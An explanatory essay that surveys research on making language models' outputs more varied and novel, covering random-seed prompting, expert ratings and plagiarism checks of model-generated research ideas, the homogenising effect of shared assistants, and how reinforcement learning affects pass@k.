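Even a meaningless token can change how a text begins. In *Moir* (2026), OLMo 2 7B wrote texts without a request, and more than 52% of them began with the same token, a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Putting one random token in front reduced the share of the most common opening to 0.66%. More varied openings don't necessarily mean more varied ideas, though, and a request would constrain the text far more.

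*Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) tested the approach by adding an unrelated word or sentence to the prompt. The answers became more varied, but adding more random words did not significantly increase the variety further. The effect on stories and humour is still unknown.

### A random string that the model writes itself

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) have the model write a random string, use it to make a choice, and then answer. Suppose the model has to pick rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, and it writes "k7Q2". Computers store these characters as the numbers 107, 55, 81 and 50, which add up to 293. Dividing that by 3 leaves a remainder of 2. If the remainders 0, 1 and 2 stand for rock, paper and scissors, the answer is scissors. The prompt doesn't explain this procedure, but DeepSeek-R1 often came up with it.

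Language models write rather poor random strings, but adding up many characters evens out the bias. Let $M$ be the number of options, and let $d_i$ measure how far the remainder of character $i$ is from an even split, with 0 meaning perfectly even. If the characters are independent and $M$ is a prime number, the final choice is off from an even split by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2} \prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i$$

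With three options and every $d_i$ at 0.2, the limit is about 0.018 after four characters and less than one in a million after 16. (Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for dependent characters, using a more complicated way of combining them.)

The formula assumes correct arithmetic. In a harder task with nine options, DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the target with strings of about 24 characters. Longer strings made it less accurate, which Misaki and Akiba attribute to calculation errors. Another model, QwQ-32B, began 947 of 1,000 strings with the digit 7. This usually did no harm, but in 50 cases the model based a coin toss on the first character alone. In 45 of those cases the string started with 7, and 43 of the 45 gave tails.

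When it works, the method is very accurate. Misaki and Akiba asked DeepSeek-R1 for heads 30% of the time and tails 70%. With an ordinary prompt, its answers missed the target by an average of 26 percentage points over 100 tosses. With the string, they missed by 4 points, the same as a conventional random number generator.

The gains are smaller on open questions. The table shows DeepSeek-R1's results on NoveltyBench, where it answered each request eight times. The utility score also accounts for quality.

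| Method | Distinct answers out of 8 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Told to vary its answer | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| The same, at temperature 1.0 instead of 0.6 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Request reworded each time | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Random string supplied from outside | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| Random string written by the model | 6.19 | 5.92 |

A string supplied from outside gave 87% of the gain in distinct answers, so it matters little whether the model writes the string itself. Geng and colleagues used a version of the prompt that supplies a ready-made string and forbids the model to write its own. This also avoids the problem of the model's strings always starting with 7. Where users can change the temperature, doing that alone gave more than half of the gain and had the best utility score.

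The model's reasoning shows why arithmetic helps less here. For most requests, the model listed candidate answers and used the string to pick one. This spreads its choices more evenly over the list, but the list still consists of the first answers the model generates. For creative requests, it more often set up a template with slots for things like a character, a place and a problem, and used the string to fill each one. This can produce stories that no list would have included, though the pieces may not fit together.

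### Why it may help to choose the idea first

The writer of a joke has to choose the punchline before writing the setup. In a pun about what shoes spies wear, the writer has to think of "sneakers" first, because that word connects "shoes" with "spies". A sampler that adds randomness one token at a time never directly chooses the punchline in advance.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, studied this problem with small puzzles. In one, a model learns a network of parents and children and has to write two children followed by the parent they share. As with the pun, the connecting item comes last. They scored a set of outputs by

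$$\frac{\text{different outputs that are valid and not in the training data}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

so that gibberish, repetition and copying all count against the model.

Their method, *seed-conditioning*, puts an unrelated random string in front of every training example. After training, the model's outputs varied with each new string even under greedy decoding, when the string was the only source of randomness. Seed-conditioning did about as well as temperature sampling, and better in some tests. Without a seed, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored close to zero on the puzzles even with temperature sampling.

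Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a model without a seed has to keep many possible ideas open and average over them at every token, while a seed may let it commit to one idea and develop it. They describe this as speculation and say they don't understand why arbitrary strings lead to meaningful variety. In some tests with a smaller model, the advantage of using seeds appeared only when the sampler was limited to the most likely tokens.

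The result also doesn't show that pasting a random string into an ordinary chat will help, because these models, unlike commercial chatbots, learned during training to connect strings with outputs. String Seed of Thought avoids this problem by having the model write out the connection in its reasoning.

### A random noun and three letters

Someone looking for a research topic or a wedding dress may want to see hundreds of options before choosing. Luo, King and colleagues, in *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, call this a search quest. They designed a method called Recoding-Decoding that keeps producing new options without any retraining:

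1. Draw a random noun from the 2,000 most common in English, and put it before the request, as in "Related to FOOD".
2. Draw the first three letters of a random common word, such as "Pas", and place them where the next sentence of the answer will begin.
3. Have the model complete that sentence.
4. Add the sentence to the answer, discard the noun, and draw a new noun and new letters for the next sentence.
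5. Stop when the answer is long enough, then have a model correct the grammar.

Given the noun "FOOD" and the opening letters "Pas", a request for a world history topic might produce "Pasta and the silk road", while "SKY" and "Tib" might produce "Tibetan sky burials". The noun moves the model towards a different subject, and the letters rule out its usual first words. Either works alone, but using both works best.

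The method needs a model that will continue a half-written sentence. Chatbots tend to treat the stray letters as a typo, so the researchers tell them to simulate a text-completion service. The grammar correction doubles token use.

In one test, GPT-5.1 was asked for five interesting battlefields in world history 1,000 times with each method. Ordinary sampling produced 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America. Recoding-Decoding produced 1,307, including many in Asia, Africa and Australia. Its relevance score was 0.98, compared with 1.00 for ordinary sampling.

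The researchers also ran 50 brainstorming topics 1,000 times each. The new method covered nearly all the groups of ideas that ordinary sampling found, while ordinary sampling covered only 30 to 40% of the new method's groups. For advertising campaigns, new ideas were still appearing at almost the original rate after 1,000 runs. The rate fell for fashion accessories, presumably because there are fewer kinds of accessory to name. The method also gave more variety than raising the temperature, asking for different answers, or keeping earlier answers in the conversation.

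The battlefield count is the most convincing of these results, because it is clear whether two names refer to the same battle. The main results for other topics group answers by embedding similarity, which probably overstates how varied the method's ideas are. A prompt about food adds food words to the answer, and those words alone can put two similar ideas in different groups. On NoveltyBench, five answers to the same request were all different for 95% of requests with Recoding-Decoding and 82% with human writers, though vocabulary may account for some of that gap.

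A relevant answer can still be false. Luo and colleagues wanted the correction step to check facts too, but left this out because a model that checks facts tends to turn unusual answers back into conventional ones. Some of the 1,307 battlefields could therefore be misdescribed or invented. They also don't score how good the ideas are, because they think each user has to judge that.

### Material with something in it

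The writer Gwern Branwen argues that chance alone isn't enough. Branwen's *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025) summarises an earlier post, "Adding Bits Beats AI Slop", which argues that intensive search and personalization seem critical for turning mediocre output into something good. Search means generating many versions and selecting among them, and personalization means giving the model information about the writer.

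The "bits" in that title are units of information. A request for a metaphor about time contains little information that other people's requests don't, so the model will probably give similar answers to all of them. Adding a noun chosen at random from a list of 2,000 adds about 11 bits. A random string of 24 characters adds more than 150, but the string has nothing to do with time, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much the answer will improve. Notes from a user's own work may add fewer bits than the string, but they can give the model something to write about.

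Branwen describes several ways to supply such information. A model can interview the writer, or read the writer's earlier work and draw up a style manual from it. It can also suggest edits to a good piece of writing. These edits usually make the piece sound more like a chatbot, so the writer reverses them and gives them to the model as examples of what to avoid. The evidence for these methods is one writer's experience, not a controlled comparison.

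Padmakumar and colleagues tested one kind of added material on a base model that needed five examples of each task in its prompt. They replaced randomly chosen examples with ones that had scored in the top 10% for novelty. The model's output became slightly more novel and slightly lower in quality, though the effect varied by task.

Another way to add information is to use a different persona for each call, as Deng, Brucks and Toubia did for product ideas. A persona can be drawn at random, but unlike a random string, it includes needs and habits that a product can serve.

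If a prompt asks for an explanation from an unexpected field, the model picks the field, and it may well pick the same one for everybody. A researcher who wants to know why people in large cities walk faster could instead draw a field at random from a library's subject list, or paste in an obscure paper on how ants move along crowded trails. If the paper reported that slow ants hold up the ones behind them, the model might suggest that crowds should make people walk more slowly, so something else must explain the faster walking. The researcher could test that by comparing busy and quiet streets in the same city.

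That example is invented, and researchers have tested random words more thoroughly than obscure papers or private notes. Still, it suggests that we can tell useful variation from noise by removing the added material from the answer and seeing what is left. If "Related to FOOD" turns time into a river of soup, removing the soup leaves the familiar comparison of time to a river. A claim about slow walkers that came from the ant paper would still make sense without the ants, and it could be tested and found wrong.

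## Whether models' ideas are new to experts

A newcomer and a specialist can read the same answer and honestly disagree about whether it contains anything new. Surprisal can express this disagreement if the probability comes from the reader's own expectations instead of from other models' answers. For a reader $R$ and an idea $a$, the surprise is

$$s_R(a) = -\log_2 p_R(a)$$

where $p_R(a)$ is the chance the reader would have given, beforehand, of finding that idea in the answer.

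Suppose 40% of specialists, when asked why people in large cities walk faster, would list the explanation that higher wages make their time worth more. A specialist who knows this would give the explanation a 40% chance of appearing, so reading it provides only 1.3 bits of information. It provides 6.6 bits to a reader who gave it a 1% chance.

A model's most common answer tends to surprise newcomers but not specialists, because the model and the specialists learned from much of the same literature. That makes a model very useful to a newcomer, who needs the field's standard answers first. It is a mistake, though, to treat one's own surprise as evidence that the field would be surprised too.

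Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models ten times each to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The models gave only Euclid's proof, although at least 200 proofs exist. Euclid's proof may astonish a student who has never seen it, but any number theorist already knows it.

The people whose ratings shape a model are often closer to students than to experts. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* argues that preference training predicts what most people like and underserves readers with more demanding tastes. According to the essay, ordinary raters prefer poems from mode-collapsed models.

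### Known, wrong or trivial

An idea that would surprise specialists isn't necessarily a good one, since they may never mention it because they have good reasons to reject it. A disappointing idea can fail in three ways, which these invented answers to the walking question illustrate:

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Higher wages make time more valuable | Search the literature |
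| New but wrong | Tall buildings channel the wind, which pushes people along | Compare people walking with the wind and against it |
| New but trivial | A framework that integrates wages, crowding and age | Ask what it predicts that its parts don't |

A single novelty score can easily mix these up. A reviewer who doesn't know the literature will give the known idea a high score, and no reviewer can tell from a proposal alone whether the method works.

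Prompting a model to avoid familiar answers can also lead it to give invalid ones. Kirsten and colleagues asked models for stories about well-known members of various professions, then repeatedly asked for new names, listing those already used. This produced far more valid names than repeating the plain request, but 71% of the names from one model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid.

### Expert ratings of research ideas

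Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 natural language processing researchers for the best-known comparison of models' ideas with experts' ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Forty-nine wrote one research idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with some doing both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same seven topics, all about ways of prompting language models. Another model rewrote every proposal in the same style, so that the writing wouldn't reveal whether the idea came from a person or a model.

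The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, on a scale that started at 1. That gap is a little under half a standard deviation, and it remained when Si and colleagues averaged by idea or by reviewer. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher overall, but chance could explain both differences.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. Most of the researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The model generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, and a ranking system picked the best. Reviewers also agreed only 56% of the time about which ideas were among the best and worst, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

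Many of those 4,000 ideas were repetitive. Si and colleagues listed the titles of earlier ideas in the prompt and told the model not to repeat them, but only about 200 ideas had an embedding similarity of 0.8 or less to every earlier idea. The number of distinct ideas may be higher, since two different ideas on a narrow topic can easily score above 0.8. But Si and colleagues chose that threshold after inspecting pairs by hand, and the number of distinct ideas clearly levelled off as the model generated more.

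### Borrowed ideas

The reviewers in that study scored novelty and had no particular reason to suspect copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to assume that a proposal was plagiarised and look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents, of which 36 were new proposals from a slightly reduced version of Si and colleagues' system and 14 were showcase examples that other researchers had published.

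The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. These authors confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 24% of the documents. The figure rises to 36% if it includes documents for which the authors couldn't be reached. Only two of the 50 documents scored 1.

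Two of the four showcase proposals from Si and colleagues' study were among the confirmed cases. One proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had described the same technique, calling it a weighted adjacency matrix, and its authors confirmed the match. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had missed it.

Researchers also reinvent each other's methods, and Gupta and Pruthi didn't ask anyone to search human proposals with the same suspicion, so nobody knows how much of the 24% is peculiar to models. The instruction to presume plagiarism could also have raised the scores, although the researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered several of them substantially. The study does establish that a good review isn't enough to show that an idea is new. Someone who knows the area has to look for the idea under other names.

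Software isn't yet a dependable substitute for experts because it often fails to find the paper a method came from. In a separate test, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise existing papers as new proposals. When given both the proposal and its source, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the source with an academic search engine, they caught 69% and 51% respectively. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 it received.

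### What happened when people tried the ideas

A proposal can be original and still fail. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from the earlier study without telling them whether a person or the model had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Reviewers who didn't know the ideas' origins then scored the results.

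| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. They ended up below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. So the follow-up removed the model's apparent advantage but did not show that people's ideas were better.

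The drop in effectiveness is easy to understand, because reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that otherwise there might be no paper at all. The drop in novelty is harder to explain, because the methods hadn't changed. A stricter panel can't be the whole explanation, since the human ideas kept their novelty score. Perhaps a full paper made it easier to recognise familiar methods, or perhaps disappointing results lowered every score. Either way, the original novelty score of 5.64 partly reflected how promising the proposals sounded.

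Some model proposals also required more than a small project could provide. Six of them included evaluation by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out these six proposals didn't change the findings.

### Newer models

Three studies from 2026 test models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the studies carried out the models' ideas, so they provide evidence about whether the ideas are already known or trivial, but only indirect evidence about whether the ideas work.

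In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) gave a computer science professor 30 pairs of abstracts. One abstract in each pair came from a highly rated paper at a 2026 machine learning conference, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the other from the name of a research area. Without knowing which was which, the professor chose the human idea as more novel all 30 times and judged none of the generated ideas novel.

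The human competition was much tougher than in the 2024 study, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Every human abstract came from a paper in the top tenth of its area whose reviewers had praised its originality, and the model had one attempt, with no access to the literature. The judging instructions also gave no credit for trivial innovation, so "not novel" covered both known ideas and obvious combinations.

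Many systems that generate ideas use another model to judge novelty, and Sternlicht and colleagues found such judges very unstable. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. A single model judge's verdict is therefore weak evidence that a system's ideas are more novel.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked at what kinds of ideas models propose. For each of 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the titles and abstracts of those works and each proposed an idea.

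Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model, started from the observation that separate lines of research ought to be connected, compared with only 12% of the published papers. In a closer look at two of the models, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of their summarised ideas, against 2% of people's. People were about ten times as likely as the models to replace some part of an existing method. When Qwen3-8B reasoned first, the share of its ideas that connected lines of research rose from 50% to 71%.

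The task encourages this kind of answer, since anyone given a handful of papers and asked to find a gap across them will be tempted to combine them. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts, but the researchers who wrote the real papers never had to start from that handful. Connecting two fields can also be a major contribution. The finding is consistent with the complaint that models' ideas are new but trivial, but it doesn't quite prove it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals were about as specific as the human ones.

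In the largest of the three studies, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models searched the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The study then checked how well the proposals matched papers that researchers published from January to August 2026.

A language model summarised every paper and proposal in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A part of a human paper counted as matched if at least one of the five most similar proposals agreed with it. Rare agreements counted for more, with a weight of

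$$w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of human papers that agree with a similar human paper on part $i$. If 80% of papers shared their type of contribution with a neighbour, a match on it would count for 0.3. If 5% shared a research plan, a match would count for 4.3.

Human papers matched other human papers at a level of 11 to 14%, depending on the area. The models reached only 18% of that level on average. They often matched the problems and motivations in human papers, but rarely the approaches and plans.

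Checking whether proposals match human papers is an odd test of originality, because a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score zero. Zhong and colleagues therefore had experts review proposals without knowing their source. The proposals that matched no human paper got the worst reviews, which suggests that most of them were weak ideas rather than overlooked discoveries.

Making the proposals more varied didn't help much either. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was given only a research area, its proposals scored 13 to 19% for diversity of ideas, compared with 84 to 88% for human papers. Assigning topics and giving the model access to earlier proposals raised this to 52 to 63%, but its proposals still matched no more than 4% of the human ideas in any area.

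Some of the gap comes from a comparison that is unfair to the models. The human authors could react to events in 2026, and their papers survived months of work, while the proposals are first drafts. Several of the models are also small and cheap. But capability doesn't seem to be the main factor. In machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, reached a match of 6.0%, while Flash-Lite, released 15 months later, reached at most 2.3%. Perhaps vaguer proposals match more papers.

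### The range of claims in a web search

Most people ask models for information more often than for research ideas, and the natural comparison for information is a search engine. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, using 200 prompts per topic. They split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Their score is the effective number of different claims.

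The top 40 Google results for a topic contained an effective 3,110 claims on average. The best model, GPT-5, gave 2,621, so the search results were about 19% more varied. The gap is surprisingly small, but the comparison is between 40 web pages and answers to 200 prompts, and a user who asks once sees only a small part of what the model could say. The most common claims were broad statements that a specialist would already know.

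In three of the four model families, newer versions made a wider range of claims than older ones. Giving a model excerpts from web pages also widened the range considerably. But larger models had a narrower range than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues tentatively attribute this to better memorisation.

The gap also depends on which specialist is reading. For five of eight countries, the models' answers about local people and events covered significantly more of the content in the English Wikipedia than in the local-language edition. A historian who reads only English might think such an answer is complete when a colleague from the country would notice omissions.

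The study measured the range of claims but didn't check whether they were true. Some of the extra variety on the web must be mistakes.

### When everyone gets the same idea

An idea can stop being new to a reader because other people use the same model. Suppose a grant reviewer expects an idea to appear in 1% of applications. The first application that contains it carries 6.6 bits of surprise. If half of the applicants use an assistant that suggests the idea 60% of the time, it will appear in at least 30% of applications. Once the reviewer has noticed this, each new appearance carries at most 1.7 bits, and the idea no longer sets an application apart, even though it is as good as before.

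In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some people story ideas from a model and compared their stories with those of people who had no such help. According to the summary in *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the ideas made individual stories more novel and more useful, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with help were also more alike. Less creative writers would be expected to gain more if a model mostly supplies ideas that more creative writers would have had anyway.

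Other researchers have found the same combination. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which people brainstormed with ChatGPT and produced ideas that resembled one another. It also reports that human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did, though GPT-4 wrote its essays alone rather than with a person.

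*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) studied groups in which different shares of people worked with the same AI agent. The agent improved each person's work and saved them effort, but variety across the group fell as more people used it. More of the variety remained when people worked with the agent in smaller steps and when they had agents that behaved differently from one another.

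Convergence isn't always a loss. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players, which found that players who used AI analysis improved but converged on similar openings. If those openings are better, the players have learned something. There is less reason to think that one choice of story or research topic is best for everyone.

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that much of the dispute over whether AI helps creativity comes from confusing the novelty of one work with the diversity of a population. They think the narrowing of diversity is real but avoidable. That seems right given the results with differing agents, but most people currently choose among a few popular assistants, which often give similar answers.

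### Questions that nobody has asked

All of these studies give the model a topic, a profession or a set of papers. In *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?*, the historian Dan Cohen (2026) argues that the most valuable part of research comes earlier, when scholars decide what to ask. He describes chatbots as machines for answering questions, but says scholars most admire the ability to ask unusual ones.

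Cohen's example is the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who in 1967 asked how long the coast of Britain is. The answer depends on the length of the ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the inlets and gives a longer coast. Mandelbrot's work on such shapes led to fractal geometry. Cohen doubts that a language model trained on everything written before 1966 would have been curious about the coastline.

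Cohen extends the argument to AI's successes in science. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, searches an enormous space, but people defined that space. Most of the mathematics problems that AI had solved when he wrote came from Paul Erdős. AI has since solved much more famous problems, but people posed those too. Cohen places such work in what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called *normal science*, which solves puzzles within an existing framework. Kuhn argued that new frameworks come from repeated encounters with *anomalies*, observations that don't fit the existing one.

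One good reply is that the coastline anomaly was already in print before Mandelbrot wrote about it. His paper quotes an earlier remark that the left bank of the Vistula gets longer the more precisely one measures it, and it relies on measurements of coasts and borders that the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had collected. A system that searched the literature for quantities that keep changing as they are measured more precisely could in principle have flagged the anomaly. Cohen comes close to conceding this when he suggests that AI could show scholars items an ordinary search would miss, or report what nobody has studied in an area.

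The results from *IdeaTaste* also seem to conflict with the view that models are good at answers and bad at questions, since the models matched people's research problems more often than their approaches. Cohen could fairly respond that a field was already pursuing these problems, so they are normal science too. Some researchers are looking for less conventional ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), for example, is about sampling coherent research directions that people would be unlikely to think of.

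The rest of Cohen's argument concerns judgment. Libraries contain many measurements that don't fit, and most are errors or curiosities. Mandelbrot saw that the one about the coast of Britain mattered and worked out what followed from it. People could test whether a model can do the same by training one only on older texts and asking it for promising questions. But a long enough list would include the coast of Britain by luck, so the fair measure is how many questions someone would have to read and try to answer before reaching one worth the effort.

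## Generating many candidates and testing them

One way to find new ideas with a language model is to generate many candidates, test each one and keep whatever passes. How well this works depends on how often the model produces a good idea and how long each test takes. If one candidate in a million is good, someone who can test a thousand a second needs about 17 minutes to find it, while someone who needs a month for each test would take about 83,000 years.

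### What narrowing does to a search

Suppose a model answers a question with one common idea 60% of the time and with each of twenty rare ideas 2% of the time, and one of the rare ideas is the good one. If an idea has probability $p$, the chance that it turns up at least once in $n$ separate samples is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.02 and $n$ at 100, that is 87%. On average, about 17 of the twenty rare ideas will appear.

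Now sharpen the distribution by squaring every probability and rescaling. The common idea goes up to 97.8% and each rare one drops to about 0.11%. The chance of seeing the good idea in 100 samples falls to 10%, and only about two of the twenty rare ideas will appear. Higher powers are much harsher:

| Power | Probability of each rare idea | Chance of the good idea in 100 samples | Samples needed for an 87% chance |
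|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 87% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.11% | 10% | about 1,900 |
| 3 | 0.0037% | 0.4% | about 55,000 |
| 6 | about 1 in 730 million | about 1 in 7 million | about 1.5 billion |

So mild narrowing means the search needs more samples, but it is still feasible because 1,900 short answers cost very little. Typicality bias would produce the sixth power with the settings in the earlier example of three jokes, and at that power plain sampling is hopeless for most purposes.

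Most of the extra samples repeat the common idea, and repeats don't need to be tested again. The number of ideas to test stays at 21 however sharp the distribution is. Narrowing the distribution therefore adds much more work to generating ideas than to testing them, at least when a program can recognise repeats. The researchers who tried out ideas for Si and colleagues spent an average of 103 hours on each. At that rate, testing 21 ideas would take one person about a year, whether generating them took 100 samples or many thousands.

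### Solving a problem in many attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can sharpen a model too, so researchers have asked whether it makes a model worse at this kind of search. They measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. The formula above gives this chance for each problem, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

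A model can improve on pass@1 and get worse on pass@k. Suppose it can use two methods, one that solves 80% of the problems on a test and one that solves the other 20%, and picks between them with equal odds on each attempt. It scores 50% with one attempt per problem and 99.9% with ten. If training makes it pick the first method 95% of the time, it scores 77% with one attempt but only 88% with ten.

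Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The base models did worse than their trained versions with few attempts but better with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. When the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard grade-school problems it had answered correctly, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

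They also found that the problems the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but doesn't give it new ways to reason. In their test, adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) repeats the comparison on Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. It concludes that the training "does not expand" what a model can solve, but the drop is weak evidence for this, since it would amount to a single problem on a test of 30.

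The main reply is that the falling total hides real gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed problems that a base model with 7 billion parameters had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Luck could account for part of the gain, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

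They argue that this happens because most of the practice goes to the wrong problems. In a typical setup, the model attempts each training problem eight times per round. If it succeeds once, its chance per attempt is probably near one in eight, which makes success within 256 attempts practically certain. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. On two difficult tests, training from the fifth round to the twentieth raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

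Chen and colleagues tried training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. With no successes to reinforce, the training can only make the failed attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests. A more refined version, which gives most weight to problems with few successes, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four tests. The biggest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3%, was on a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so it represents three more problems solved. Pass@1 was slightly lower than with the best ordinary training.

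Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues against gains of this kind with a theorem. A model in this theory has a fixed list of strategies, and training changes only how often it uses each one:

$$w_j \propto w_j^{(0)}\, e^{\tau f_j}$$

Here $w_j^{(0)}$ is how often the model uses strategy $j$ at the start, $f_j$ is the strategy's average success and $\tau$ is the amount of training. If each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, using one strategy more often means using another less often, and the model then does worse on the problems that need the other one, as in the example with two methods.

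The theorem holds under its assumptions, but it assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't represent a model learning a new one, which is what the dispute is about. Liu also proves that the drawback disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. The base model eventually overtakes the trained model only if the hardest problems depend on strategies with below-average success, which may or may not be true of real tests.

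Results from a much larger model suggest that both sides may be partly right. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model using reinforcement learning without any human examples. They describe an early discovery phase, which extended the range of problems the model could solve, followed by a longer phase of sharpening within that range.

Outside help has a clearer effect. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions raised its success rate at every number of attempts. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gives guidance on problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, before reinforcement learning begins. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's level in three model families. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*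 (2026) attributes the difference to what the model is exposed to during training. Without outside help, training mostly reweights the attempts the model was already making.

Ordinary training on checkable answers seems to leave a model unable to solve some problems it could otherwise have solved with hundreds of attempts. The loss is often a few percentage points and sometimes nearly ten, but choosing different training problems can avoid much of it. The loss hardly matters on easy problems. When Karouzos and colleagues allowed 16 attempts at each grade-school mathematics problem, every version of OLMo 3 solved 94 to 97% of them, although on the first attempt the base model solved only 56% and the final Think model 93%.

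Pass@k also counts solved problems, not different approaches. A model that solves every problem the same way can get a perfect score, so none of these results shows how many different ideas remain after the training.

### Beliefs about algorithms that AI overturned

Such a search works best in mathematics, because a proof is right or wrong however strange it looks. In October 2026, a model's proof disproved two beliefs that many computer scientists had relied on in their work.

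The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem asks for the shortest distance between every two of $n$ points in a network, and the classical methods take about $n^3$ steps. Decades of work had made both only slightly faster, and the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were that no algorithm could lower the exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms that take about $n^{1.9992}$ steps for 3SUM and $n^{2.9995}$ for APSP.

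For a million numbers, the lower exponent alone saves about 1%, and the algorithms' enormous fixed overhead cancels this out. The algorithms matter because they refute the hypotheses. Researchers had also linked many other problems to these two to show that the others were probably just as hard. Many of those links can now be used in the other direction, to give faster algorithms for the other problems. One example is tree edit distance, the smallest total change needed to turn one branching structure into another, which helps biologists compare RNA molecules. The best general methods for computing it took about $n^3$ steps, and a new one takes about $n^{2.9995}$.

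The result does not speed up every problem linked to 3SUM. Finding three points on one line, among $n$ points in a plane, is known to be at least as hard as 3SUM, which was a reason to think that nobody could do it in far fewer than $n^2$ steps. The result removes that reason, but nobody has found a faster method. The result also does not affect some other well-known beliefs, such as the belief that testing whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes about as long as trying every combination of true and false values.

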